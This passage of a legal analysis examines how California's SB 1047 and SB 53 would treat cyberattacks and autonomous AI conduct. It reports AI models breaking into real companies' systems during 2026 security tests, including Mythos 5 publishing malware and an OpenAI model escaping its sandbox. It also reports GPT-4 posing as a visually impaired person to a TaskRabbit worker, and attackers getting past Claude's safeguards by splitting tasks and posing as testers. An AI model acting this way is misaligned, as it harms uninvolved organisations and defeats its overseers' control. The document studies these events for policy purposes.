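The February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare best fits the bill's $500 million threshold and its definition of critical infrastructure. The company processes insurance claims and payments for a large share of American health care. After the attack, pharmacies and clinics across the country struggled to check patients' insurance coverage or get paid. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, estimated that the attack cost it about $3.1 billion that year. So many Californian clinics relied on the system that its failure would very likely have had a debilitating effect on public health in the state.

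NotPetya was malicious software that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in June 2017. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion, but category (B) counted only damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. The losses of Mondelez, a biscuit and chocolate maker, would not have qualified. The shipping company Maersk's losses might have, because the attack closed its terminal at the Port of Los Angeles. Maersk estimated those losses at $250 million to $300 million, so the state would have needed to count damage to other critical infrastructure to reach $500 million. NotPetya would probably still have met the threshold, but by a much smaller margin than the $10 billion total suggests.

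The Colonial Pipeline attack shows the effect of the words "in the state". Colonial, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the East Coast, shut its pipeline from 7 to 12 May 2021 after ransomware infected its business computers. Drivers queued for petrol across the Southeast. Most people would call the pipeline critical infrastructure, but it does not supply California. The cost is also uncertain. The ransom was less than one percent of the $500 million threshold, and a court would have had to decide how much of the disruption to fuel supplies to count as damage.

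The attacks on CDK Global and Jaguar Land Rover, by contrast, were costly, but it is doubtful that either company counts as critical infrastructure. CDK provides software to thousands of North American car dealers, and the consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated that its shutdown in June 2024 cost them about $1 billion. Some of those dealers were in California, but a few weeks of slow car sales did not debilitate the state's economic security.

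Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, stopped production for about five weeks after a cyberattack in late summer 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion. Federal agencies count vehicle manufacturing as part of a critical sector, but the British factories would not have met SB 1047's test of effects in California. Whether the losses reached the $500 million threshold would also depend on the meaning of "damage". The company reported £196 million (about $260 million) in direct costs for the quarter, around half the threshold. The £1.9 billion estimate includes lost production and the losses of thousands of suppliers and dealers.

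### Whether the threshold was too high

The Future of Life Institute, which wanted the weapons clause to cover property damage, also objected that the $500 million figure was too high and that developers could not assess it in testing.

The second objection is more serious. A developer can test whether a model can break into a simulated company network, but the cost of a real attack depends largely on the victim. The attackers who broke into Change Healthcare used stolen login details on a remote access system that lacked multi-factor authentication. The same technique might have cost an ordinary company a few million dollars. This attack cost billions because so much of American health care depended on one firm, and testing a model would not have revealed that dependence.

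The bill's supporters could reply that they aimed only at extreme harm. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill would prohibit the use of models "only in extreme cases" involving unreasonable risks of mass casualties or massive economic damage. A lower threshold would have required developers to plan for ordinary cybercrime, which existing laws already address, and would have strengthened the complaint that the bill was too burdensome.

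This reply explains why the figure was high, but not how a developer could test for it. Developers would have had to use a model's capabilities as a proxy. If a model could break into well-defended networks and spread through them without much help, its developer should have assumed that someone could use it to cause $500 million in damage, because less capable tools had already caused more. The threshold would have been hardest to apply to a model that made moderately skilled attackers somewhat faster.

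The past attacks also weaken the claim that $500 million was too high. Several in the preceding decade had exceeded that amount, so the threshold did not limit the bill to unprecedented disasters. The critical infrastructure requirement excluded at least as many of the costly attacks in the table as the dollar threshold did.

### SB 53's narrower clause

SB 53 doubled the dollar threshold to $1 billion and changed most of the surrounding definition. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, counts only "damage to, or loss of, property" toward that figure. A cyberattack by a model counts as contributing to a catastrophic risk only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

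The condition about human oversight probably matters more than the higher figure. Under SB 1047, a model that gave a hacker precise instructions for shutting down a power grid could have enabled a critical harm. Under SB 53, the same help falls outside the cyberattack clause because a human conducts the attack. SB 53 covers expert-level assistance to people only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For cyberattacks, it leaves out the danger that most worried SB 1047's drafters in July 2024, when their text mentioned only instructions.

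The word "property" may also reduce the total. SB 53 defines it as tangible or intangible property, which should include data and money. It is less clear whether "loss of property" includes the income a hospital loses when it cannot treat patients for a week. Most of the losses from the attack on Jaguar Land Rover were lost income of this kind.

SB 53 does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage or loss, according to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill shortly before its passage. The committee lists this among several changes that narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. If an attack cost a utility $300 million and its shares lost $2 billion in value, the $2 billion would not count under SB 53. Under SB 1047, the state could at least have tried to include it.

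SB 53 also requires the harm to come from "a single incident" and does not mention a series. The 60 hospital attacks by one gang would total more than $1 billion, but a developer could argue that they were 60 incidents of $20 million each. The state would have to treat the whole campaign as one incident, and that is easier to justify for a program that spreads by itself, as NotPetya did, than for separate attacks over several months.

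SB 53 is broader in one respect, because its cyberattack clause does not require the target to be critical infrastructure. An unsupervised model that attacked a carmaker or a software company could therefore create a catastrophic risk if the property losses were large enough.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed what it called the first reported espionage campaign in which AI did most of the work. It had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by dividing the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences.

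Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. It searched for weaknesses, wrote attack code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and stepped in for about four to six important decisions in each operation, such as whether to move from scanning a network to breaking into it.

If Claude was a covered model, the campaign clearly meets SB 1047's requirement that a model conduct a cyberattack. It might also meet the critical infrastructure requirement, since a major bank or a large chemical plant could qualify, but Anthropic did not name the victims, so their importance to California is unknown. The campaign does not meet the harm requirement, because the hackers were stealing information and Anthropic reported no deaths and no damage approaching $500 million. The theft of government or industrial secrets can be very costly in the long run,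 but the state would have struggled to estimate that cost.

The campaign was therefore not a critical harm on the known facts, though it might have been a reportable safety incident, depending on whether Claude's safeguards had critically failed. Anthropic could have argued that its monitoring caught the hackers, so its controls as a whole had worked. But the hackers had used Claude to break into several organisations before Anthropic stopped them, and the same methods could have enabled sabotage.

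The campaign fits SB 53's cyberattack clause less well, even though Claude did most of the work. People selected the targets and approved the important steps, which looks like meaningful human oversight. These people were the attackers, and their supervision did not make the campaign any safer for its victims, but the clause does not distinguish between an operator who restrains a model and one who directs it towards a target. This human involvement also distinguishes the campaign from the 2026 cases in which models broke into real systems during tests.

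### The infrastructure attacks of late 2026

*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (Newsweek, December 2026) reported an FBI warning of 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. The targets of these attacks come closer to category (B), but not everything in a critical sector meets the bill's definition. For example, an attack on a small fuel distributor in Europe would affect the energy sector but would not have a debilitating effect in California.

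The term "AI-enabled" also covers more than the bill did. It could describe an attack in which a model runs the intrusion from start to finish, which would satisfy category (B), or one in which a model only drafts phishing emails, which probably would not. Even if the model's role was large enough, the bill applied only to covered models and their derivatives.

A warning that attackers are targeting infrastructure does not establish how much damage they have done. To treat the campaigns as a critical harm, the state would have had to show mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, adjusted for inflation. It could have combined the losses from one group's attacks, but attacks by several independent groups would have raised the same problem as the 60 unconnected criminals. Under SB 53, the state would also need to identify a single incident in which a model attacked without meaningful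 human oversight, but people who plan a campaign over several months probably supervise at least part of it.

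## Harm from a model acting on its own in ways that would be crimes

Category (C) covered disasters that resulted from a model's own conduct, if a human who did the same thing would have committed a crime. It did not require an attack on critical infrastructure, or a computer attack of any kind. A model that emptied thousands of pension accounts could have qualified, and so could one that flew delivery drones into crowds. In the enrolled text, the California Legislature set four conditions:

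- The harm amounts to mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.
- The model acts with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- Its conduct results in death, great bodily injury, property damage or property loss.
- The same conduct by a human would be a Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or would amount to soliciting or aiding and abetting such a crime.

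### Severity, results and oversight

The severity condition uses the same thresholds as category (B), so the same doubts about "mass casualties" and "damage" apply. An event that meets this condition will usually meet the condition about results too, because mass casualties almost always include a death or a great bodily injury. The Penal Code defines great bodily injury as a significant or substantial physical injury.

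The condition about results matters mainly when the harm is economic. Suppose a model submits thousands of forged customs documents and halts a port for two weeks, at a cost of $700 million. Forgery is a crime that requires intent, but the delay by itself does not damage or take anyone's property, so it does not satisfy the condition. If a few containers of fruit rot on the dock, the conduct does satisfy it, because the clause sets no minimum for the property damage itself.

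The bill did not define "limited" oversight. The word must cover more than a model acting entirely alone, since otherwise the legislature would have written "no oversight". Oversight is limited when a person gives an agent a goal in the morning and checks the results at night, but not when the person reads and approves every step. It is harder to classify someone who approves every step too quickly to understand any of them. A court would probably have looked at how much control the person actually had.

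By that test, human oversight was very likely limited in the 2025 espionage campaign, because people made only the main decisions. Supervision by criminals also counted as oversight, so if a gang watched its model closely, the model's conduct could have fallen outside category (C), though not necessarily outside the other categories.

### The three mental states

California has crimes that require each of the mental states in the clause. Theft requires intent to deprive the owner of the property permanently, or for long enough that the owner loses most of its value. Unlawfully causing a fire requires only recklessness, meaning that the person knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of burning property and consciously ignored it. One form of vehicular manslaughter requires gross negligence, meaning driving so carelessly that any reasonable person would have seen a high risk of death or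 serious injury.

The manslaughter statute also punishes some drivers who kill through ordinary negligence, a lesser failure of care. Category (C) left out that offence, as well as strict liability offences, which require no guilty state of mind.

These omissions exclude many plausible accidents. Suppose a model running a chemical plant misread a faulty sensor and released a gas that killed 200 people. A court would ask whether a human operator who did the same thing would have committed a crime of the required kind. If the error was understandable, the operator would not have, so category (C) would not apply. It might apply if the model had also ignored three alarms, because a human who did that might have been grossly negligent.

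The list of mental states omits knowledge, which California's main law against computer intrusion requires. That law applies to people who "knowingly" access computers or data without permission. A developer could have argued that a crime requiring knowledge does not count as one requiring intent. A court would probably have rejected the argument, because California law requires either intent or criminal negligence for every crime, and courts normally treat a knowing act as an intentional one. The omission is still awkward in a clause about AI, since computer intrusion is among the crimes a model is most likely to commit.

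The crime also had to be one "specified in the Penal Code", and many California offences are in other codes. The ban on manipulating share prices, for example, is in the Corporations Code. If an unsupervised trading model had manipulated the market and cost investors $2 billion, the state would have had to find a Penal Code offence that covered the same conduct, such as theft by false pretences.

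### How the wording changed

| Version in 2024 | Severity | The model's independence | Crimes covered | Required result of the conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | $500 million of damage | Acts "autonomously" | Any violation of the Penal Code | None |
| 5 June | $500 million of damage | Acts "autonomously" | Any violation, by a human with the "necessary mental state" | Bodily harm, or theft of or harm to property |
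| 20 June | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Acts "autonomously" | Serious or violent felonies, by a human with the "requisite mental state" | None |
| Enrolled text | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Acts with "limited" human oversight | Penal Code crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, including helping with or soliciting them | Death, great bodily injury, property damage or property loss |

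The April text of SB 1047 counted any violation of the Penal Code, however minor, if the damage was large enough. By 5 June the bill required bodily harm or harm to property, which excluded offences such as perjury and bribery unless they led to such harm. Under this version, courts also had to imagine a human with the mental state that the crime required.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection next widened the clause to include mass casualties, in June amendments set out in its *SB 1047* (2024). Until then, if a model killed hundreds of people without causing $500 million of damage, the harm would have had to fall under another category to count as critical.

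The committee also narrowed the clause to "serious or violent" felonies, terms that the Penal Code defines by lists. The lists include murder, robbery, arson and felonies in which the offender inflicts great bodily injury, but not ordinary fraud, grand theft or computer intrusion. Under the June wording, a model that broke into a bank's systems and stole $1 billion would have fallen outside the clause, despite causing twice the required damage.

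The final wording closed that gap by covering any Penal Code crime, including misdemeanours, that required one of the three mental states. It also covered models that acted under some supervision or helped other people commit crimes. It was narrower than the April text because it left out crimes of ordinary negligence and strict liability. It also restored the requirement that the conduct cause harm, but replaced "bodily harm" with death or great bodily injury.

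The final wording made the clause harder to apply because it no longer required courts to imagine a human with the "requisite mental state". The test was only whether the conduct would be a crime "if committed by a human".

### Whose state of mind counts

Whether an act is theft often depends on what the person knew or intended. Taking a stranger's suitcase from an airport carousel, for example, is not theft if the person thought it was their own. The clause required a court to imagine a human in the model's place, but it gave no guidance on what that human knew or intended.

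Suppose a finance company tells an AI agent to raise cash before Monday and leaves it running over the weekend. The agent moves $600 million from customers' accounts into the company's own. This meets the severity, oversight and results conditions. Whether it would be theft depends on how the court reads the fourth condition, that the conduct would be a crime if a human committed it.

A court could have looked only at the conduct and assumed whatever mental state the crime required. Moving other people's money with the intention of keeping it is theft, so a model that moved the money would satisfy the condition. The June versions of the bill pointed towards this reading, and the instruction to interpret the bill liberally gives the reading some support. But it would have made the list of mental states nearly meaningless. Almost any fatal accident would be murder if somebody had done the same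 thing on purpose, so the mistake at the chemical plant would also count. The legislature had also removed the words that best supported this reading.

A second approach is to infer intent from behaviour, by asking what a jury would conclude about an employee who had the same instructions and information and acted the same way. A jury would probably infer an intent to steal if the agent's files showed that the money belonged to customers and the agent disguised the transfers as fees, but would probably find an honest mistake if the company had mislabelled the accounts as its own. The approach is also easy to apply to committee staff's example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree.

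Courts often have to infer a person's intent from circumstantial evidence, such as their conduct and what they presumably knew, according to *AB 316* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of a later bill on AI and liability.

The third possibility is to use the user's intent in place of the model's. The finance company wanted cash but did not want its agent to rob customers, so there would be no theft unless managers had ordered the agent to rob them. This reading is the easiest to apply, because users have intentions and their emails can be evidence of them. But it would exclude cases in which a model does something terrible that nobody wanted, and those were the main reason to have a separate clause on autonomous conduct. It also fits the clause's wording badly, since the clause required a court to imagine a human committing the model's conduct,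 not the user's.

Legal scholars have mostly discussed the wider problem of applying rules about intent to machines. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, so liability rules that depend on intent could let people who use these programs escape responsibility. They propose objective standards, such as presuming that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

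That proposal is closest to inferring intent from behaviour, though it would be stricter in some cases. A court would need to find only that customers' losses were a foreseeable result of the transfers, without deciding whether the finance agent "wanted" to steal. If the presumption had no limits, courts could treat some careless conduct as intentional, and category (C) was supposed to keep the two separate.

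Simon Chesterman, another legal scholar whom the committee quotes, is more doubtful that existing law can adapt. He argues that legal rules take humans as their main subject, and that even a corporation's rights and duties can be traced to human decisions. He thinks a truly autonomous AI system would challenge that arrangement. Chesterman wrote in 2020, before SB 1047, but the clause illustrates his point because the legislature could describe a model's wrongdoing only by comparing it with a person's.

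Inferring intent from behaviour is the best of the three readings. It gives effect to the bill's list of mental states and uses a method familiar to judges and juries. Its weakness is that a model's stated reasons may be poor evidence of what produced its behaviour.

### Models that do what their users ask

Category (C) did not require the model to disobey anyone, though it is easy to mistake for a clause about rogue AI. If a thief tells an agent to drain as many bank accounts as it can and leaves it running unattended, the agent acts with limited human oversight, its conduct causes property loss, and a human who did the same would be stealing. If the losses reached $500 million, the theft would be a critical harm.

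Similarly, "aiding and abetting" covers conduct that helps someone else commit a crime. An unsupervised agent might write the fake invoices for a large fraud while people collected the money. California law normally requires an accomplice to know of the criminal's purpose and to intend to help, so a court would again have to decide what a human in the model's place would have known. The term would fit an agent told to invent the invoices much better than one told by a fraudster that it was correcting genuine records.

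Solicitation, or asking someone else to commit a crime, covers cases where a model recruits a person. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, got a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to block bots, after claiming to be a person with impaired vision. Nobody suggested the worker had committed a crime, but a model could use the same method to hire someone for a break-in.

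It is less certain how far the clause applied to ordinary chat. A user who asks a chatbot for advice on fraud reads each answer and decides what to do with it, which looks like close supervision. If a court had found the oversight "limited" because the developer was not watching, category (C) would have covered advice on almost any serious crime, and the "precise instructions" requirement in category (B) would have been easy to avoid. That is a good reason to reserve category (C) for models that carry out work themselves.

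The bill's definition of a safety incident supports the view that category (C) included models that did what a user asked. One kind of incident was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The legislature therefore knew how to limit a provision to conduct that a user had not requested, but it did not limit category (C) this way. It also removed the word "autonomously" from the definition of critical harm but kept it in the definition of an incident.

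Critics complained that this choice would require developers to plan for their customers' crimes. This was part of the wider dispute over developers' responsibility for what users do.

### The break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The models were attempting "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. Irregular, a company that runs such tests for AI developers, had unintentionally left the test environments connected to the internet.

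Anthropic's cases are the best documented. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four of them. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it did to real systems | What it stated about them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user records and deleted an account | They were real but part of the exercise |
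| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, then used stolen credentials to enter a security firm's database | They were simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated systems, downloaded files and inserted a remote-control script | They were simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access, changed settings and read one person's details | They were part of the exercise |

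ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed its Muse Spark model exploited a security flaw at another company. The article also cites a report that the model changed that company's internal system. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), it guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it recognised that the companies were real.

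None of these events comes close to meeting the severity condition. The published accounts describe no deaths or injuries, and nothing like $500 million in damage. In its July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic describes the exposure of a database with several hundred rows of one company's data as the most serious impact it had found. Mythos 5's package ran on 15 outside systems, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors deliberately checking new software. PyPI, the public repository for Python software, removed the package within about an hour.

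Anthropic's cases, by contrast, clearly meet the oversight condition. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no human intervened between the models' actions. Anthropic discovered the break-ins only when it searched old transcripts, in one case about seven months after the break-in.

The bill did not specify whether "property" includes data. If it does, deleting a user's account probably counts as property damage, and changing a company's internal system might as well. Copying data is a weaker case, because the owner still has the original. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini took no information from the companies it broke into, so those break-ins would probably not meet this condition.

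Whether the break-ins meet the condition about crime depends on how a court treats intent. If it considered only conduct, nearly all of them would be computer crimes, because a human who knowingly entered those systems without permission would be breaking the law. If it attributed the user's intent to the models, none would be, because the testers wanted the models to attack fictional companies. If it inferred intent from the models' behaviour, the answer would vary by model.

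Opus 4.7 looks most like a person who was mistaken about having permission. When researchers paused its transcript and asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89 percent of the time, but 75 percent of the time it also said it had authorisation. They then replayed the episode with a notice that access was forbidden. The share of replays in which the model acted against the company fell from about 69 percent to 23 percent, and most of the remaining actions only read information. An explicit note from the operator stopped it completely. A person who honestly believed that the company had agreed to the test would have a serious defence, though a jury might question why they never checked.

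Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse. It repeatedly stated that the internet it was using was simulated. But when researchers showed separate copies of it the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1 percent of its actions. In replays, stronger signs that the targets were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not significantly change what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

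Anthropic calls this behaviour "recklessness", meaning continuing with a task even when doing so could cause harm. That is close to the legal meaning of consciously ignoring a serious risk. Under category (C), however, the state would have needed a specific offence that a person can commit recklessly, and California's computer intrusion law requires knowledge. The state's best evidence of knowledge would have been Mythos 5's early reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", before the model persuaded itself that the internet was fake.

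The investigation also shows how hard it is to establish a model's state of mind. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions and in 27 percent when researchers described the answer as a private note. Tools for reading the model's internal activity weakly suggested it had doubts it did not express, but Anthropic did not treat that evidence as decisive.

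These events would still have mattered to a developer's risk assessment before release, because a model that spent hours trying to plant malware in a repository used worldwide had shown a dangerous tendency. However, the models ran without some of the safeguards on Anthropic's public products, and the company found that Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters would have blocked the three main incidents.

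Some of the break-ins might also have been reportable safety incidents. The testers had asked for attacks on fictional targets, so attacking real companies was arguably "other than at the request of a user". The state would still have had to show that each incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and published them on 30 July. If they were reportable, its 72-hour deadline to notify the Attorney General would have passed around 27 July.

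A faulty test environment does not explain every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

### Autonomous conduct in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

AGORA's copy of SB 53 covers cyberattacks and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. It does not list arson, kidnapping, manslaughter, soliciting a crime, or aiding and abetting one. If a model killed 60 people through gross negligence, SB 1047's clause might have covered the deaths, but SB 53's list probably would not, because murder requires more than gross negligence.

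The comparison with a human raises the same problem of intent for the four named crimes. The problem does not arise for cyberattacks, which SB 53 lists separately and without that comparison. Under that wording, the attacks by Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 count as cyberattacks whatever the models believed about their targets. This is an improvement, because the evidence of autonomous behaviour is strongest for cyberattacks.

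SB 53 also requires "no meaningful" human oversight, a stricter standard than SB 1047's "limited" oversight. The test break-ins would meet both standards. Theft by an agent that drains bank accounts while the thief who sent it sleeps would probably meet both too, but if the thief checked the agent's progress every hour, the theft might meet only SB 1047's.

A separate clause of SB 53 covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", whether or not it commits a crime or acts without oversight. An obedient agent that steals for its user is not evading the user's control, so SB 53 treats losing control of a model and using one for crime as different dangers. SB 1047 had no equivalent clause. If a model had escaped its developer's control and caused a disaster without committing a listed kind of crime, the state would have had to rely on category (D).

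Anthropic's cases fit the evasion clause poorly, because the models used an internet connection that someone had left open, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape. An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 fits better. Its models used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even so, such an event contributes to a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably lead to harm above SB 53's thresholds.

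SB 53 probably did not require developers to report Anthropic's four break-ins. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Under SB 1047's broader definition, the state would have had a stronger case that developers had to report the same events promptly.

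The original 2025 wording of New York's RAISE Act, since repealed, was closer to SB 1047. It kept the comparison with a human, the three mental states, and the references to solicitation and aiding and abetting, but applied them to crimes in New York's penal law. It also required the model to act with no meaningful human intervention and dropped the separate list of results. It therefore kept SB 1047's uncertainty about intent but excluded more models that worked under partial supervision.

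### AB 316 and the defence that the AI did it

California dealt with a related question in AB 316, which Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. Under that law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) gives the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about $812. The committee's staff knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence, so AB 316 was mainly a precaution.

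TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as barring any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, including evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or partly someone else's fault. TechNet also feared that the bill would create strict liability. The committee's staff replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and defendants could still offer evidence in response. The enacted law settles much of this dispute by expressly preserving evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

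AB 316 covers far more than category (C) did, because it applies to AI systems of any size and to harm of any amount. It helps victims who sue, but it does not resolve the question of a model's intent. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked how claims that require intent, such as fraud and defamation, would work when an AI system is the source of the harm, but did not answer.

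If the company whose records Opus 4.7 downloaded sued Anthropic in California, for example, Anthropic could not defend itself by saying that Claude had acted on its own. It could still point to Irregular's misconfigured test environment and argue that it had taken reasonable care. To win a negligence claim, the company would have to show that Anthropic had not taken reasonable care, perhaps because nobody had checked the internet connection or watched the test while it ran.

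## Other harms of comparable severity, and the harms left out

Category (D) covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" if they were comparable in severity to the harms in the first three categories. It named no weapon, target or kind of conduct, so it could apply to disasters that (A), (B) and (C) did not cover. For example, if someone used a model to plan a truck bombing that killed 200 people, the first three categories would probably not apply, but (D) almost certainly would.

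Summaries of the bill often left (D) out. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), a transcript of the June hearing, Wiener describes the harm as a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon or damage above $500 million. *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, an Astral Codex Ten post about an earlier version of the bill, lists only three categories.

The bill included this category from early on. The Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the March 2024 wording as "other comparably severe threats to public safety and security". The enrolled text replaced "threats" with "grave harms", which made it clearer that a danger qualified only once it had hurt someone.

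### How courts read general words after a list

California courts have a rule for phrases like this one, called *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind". When general words accompany a list of specific things, a court normally limits the general words to things like those listed. In one older case, the Supreme Court of California considered a law on unpaid wages that listed miners, mechanics, salesmen, servants, clerks, laborers and "other persons". The court held that "other persons" meant people in the same general class, which did not include company officers.

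The Supreme Court of California explained the reason for the rule in *People v. Arias* (2008). If the legislature had wanted the general words to have their full meaning, it would not have needed to mention the specific things.

*Arias* also discusses a 1945 murder case about a statute worded more like category (D). First-degree murder then included killing by poison, torture or lying in wait, "or by any other kind of willful, deliberate, and premeditated killing". The legislature had specified what the other killings must have in common with the listed ones, much as (D) requires other harms to be comparably severe. The court still limited the phrase to killings of the same general kind.

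It is harder to say what "kind" of harm categories (A) to (C) describe. All three involve casualties or damage on a very large scale, and wrongdoing, or at least conduct that would be wrong if a human did it. (D) would have required both features on a narrow reading, but only the large scale on a broad one.

The broad reading fits the text better. Category (D) mentions only severity, and the first three categories still serve a purpose under this reading, since they set how severe a harm must be. In *Lambert Steel Co. v. Heller Financial, Inc.* (1993), a California appeal court also called the rule "by no means a rule of universal application" and said that general words should sometimes prevail to carry out a law's purpose. *Arias* notes that courts apply the rule strictly to criminal statutes, but SB 1047 was a civil bill with a clause requiring courts to interpret it liberally.

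A developer would have had a better argument where the legislature had deliberately limited another category. Legislators added the "precise instructions" requirement to category (B) in July 2024. If (D) covered every cyberattack that did enough damage, that requirement would have had almost no effect. A court would probably have refused to use (D) to get around it, so a model that only wrote phishing emails for an attack on a power company would not have qualified.

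### A power failure with no attacker

Imagine the operator of California's power grid uses a covered model to forecast demand and schedule supply. During a heatwave the model badly underestimates demand, and most of the state loses power for three days. Ninety people die, mostly from the heat, and businesses lose $4 billion. Category (B) does not apply because nobody attacked the grid. Category (C) does not apply either if a careful human could have made the same mistake.

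Blackouts can be this severe. In August 2003 a failure that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, at an estimated cost of $4 billion to $10 billion in the United States alone. One of the causes was a software fault that disabled the alarms in a utility's control room.

Whether (D) would have covered the Californian blackout depends mainly on which reading a court adopted. On the narrow reading it would not, because nobody did anything wrong. The developer could add that (C) deliberately leaves out innocent mistakes. The state could reply that (B) was meant to prevent harms such as the loss of the grid, whatever the cause. It could also cite Ari Kagan, who testified for Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, at the CalMatters hearing. Kagan gave the ability "to wipe out the electric grid of the State of California" as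 an example of the risks the bill addressed.

The state probably had the slightly better argument. Even if it won that argument, the blackout alone would not have made the developer liable, because the developer might have taken reasonable care.

### An election disinformation campaign

In the comments on the *Guide to SB 1047*, one reader imagined Newsom seeing a misleading image online, calling it a threat to democracy and telling the Attorney General to shut down the model that made it. The reader thought a court could easily stretch the words "other grave harms to public safety and security" to cover this. Another commenter replied that the state could make that argument but would lose.

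The second commenter was right, even about a much more serious case. Suppose a foreign group uses a covered model to send millions of Californians personalised messages with false voting dates, and enough people miss the election to change who becomes governor. That would be a grave harm to democracy, but nobody would have died and the lost votes could not sensibly be priced. Its consequences do not resemble those of the other three categories, so it would not qualify even under the broad reading. The answer might be different if the messages had set off riots that killed dozens of people.

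In 2022 the California Court of Appeal decided that a bumble bee could be a "fish" under the state's endangered species law. As Legal Planet's *When is a bee a fish?* (2022) explains, the Fish and Game Code has its own definition of "fish", which includes invertebrates. SB 1047 had no similar definition that turned disinformation into a harm to public safety, so this well-known decision doesn't seem to justify the sceptical reader's distrust of California's courts.

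The legislature also dealt with election deepfakes separately. While SB 1047 awaited his decision, Newsom signed several other bills, including one that required large platforms to block materially deceptive election content (Fortune, 2024). A federal judge struck that law down in August 2025. The ruling left a gap in California's election law, but it would not have been a good reason to read SB 1047 more broadly.

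The reader still worried that the bill's regulator would publish guidance on misinformation and that developers would censor their models as a precaution. Another commenter pointed out that this was a much weaker claim, because non-binding guidance is not the same as a court holding a company liable.

### Mass production of sexual deepfakes

In 2024, a user of LessWrong, an online forum with many posts about AI risk, asked how the bill would handle harm from deepfake pornography or voice-cloning fraud. The thread, *What prevents SB 1047 from triggering on deep fake porn*, has two main answers.

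The first was that no court would treat deepfake pornography, even of children, as comparable to a weapon that caused mass casualties. The writer offered to bet on this at 2 to 1 odds. They added two simpler reasons why the bill would not apply: image models cost too little to train to be covered models, and people could already make such images with other tools.

The second answer was that the $500 million threshold applied only to damage from attacks on critical infrastructure or from models acting with limited oversight, so "emotional damages, even if severe and pervasive" would not count. Another user objected that this ignored category (D) but agreed that deepfakes were unlikely to trigger the bill.

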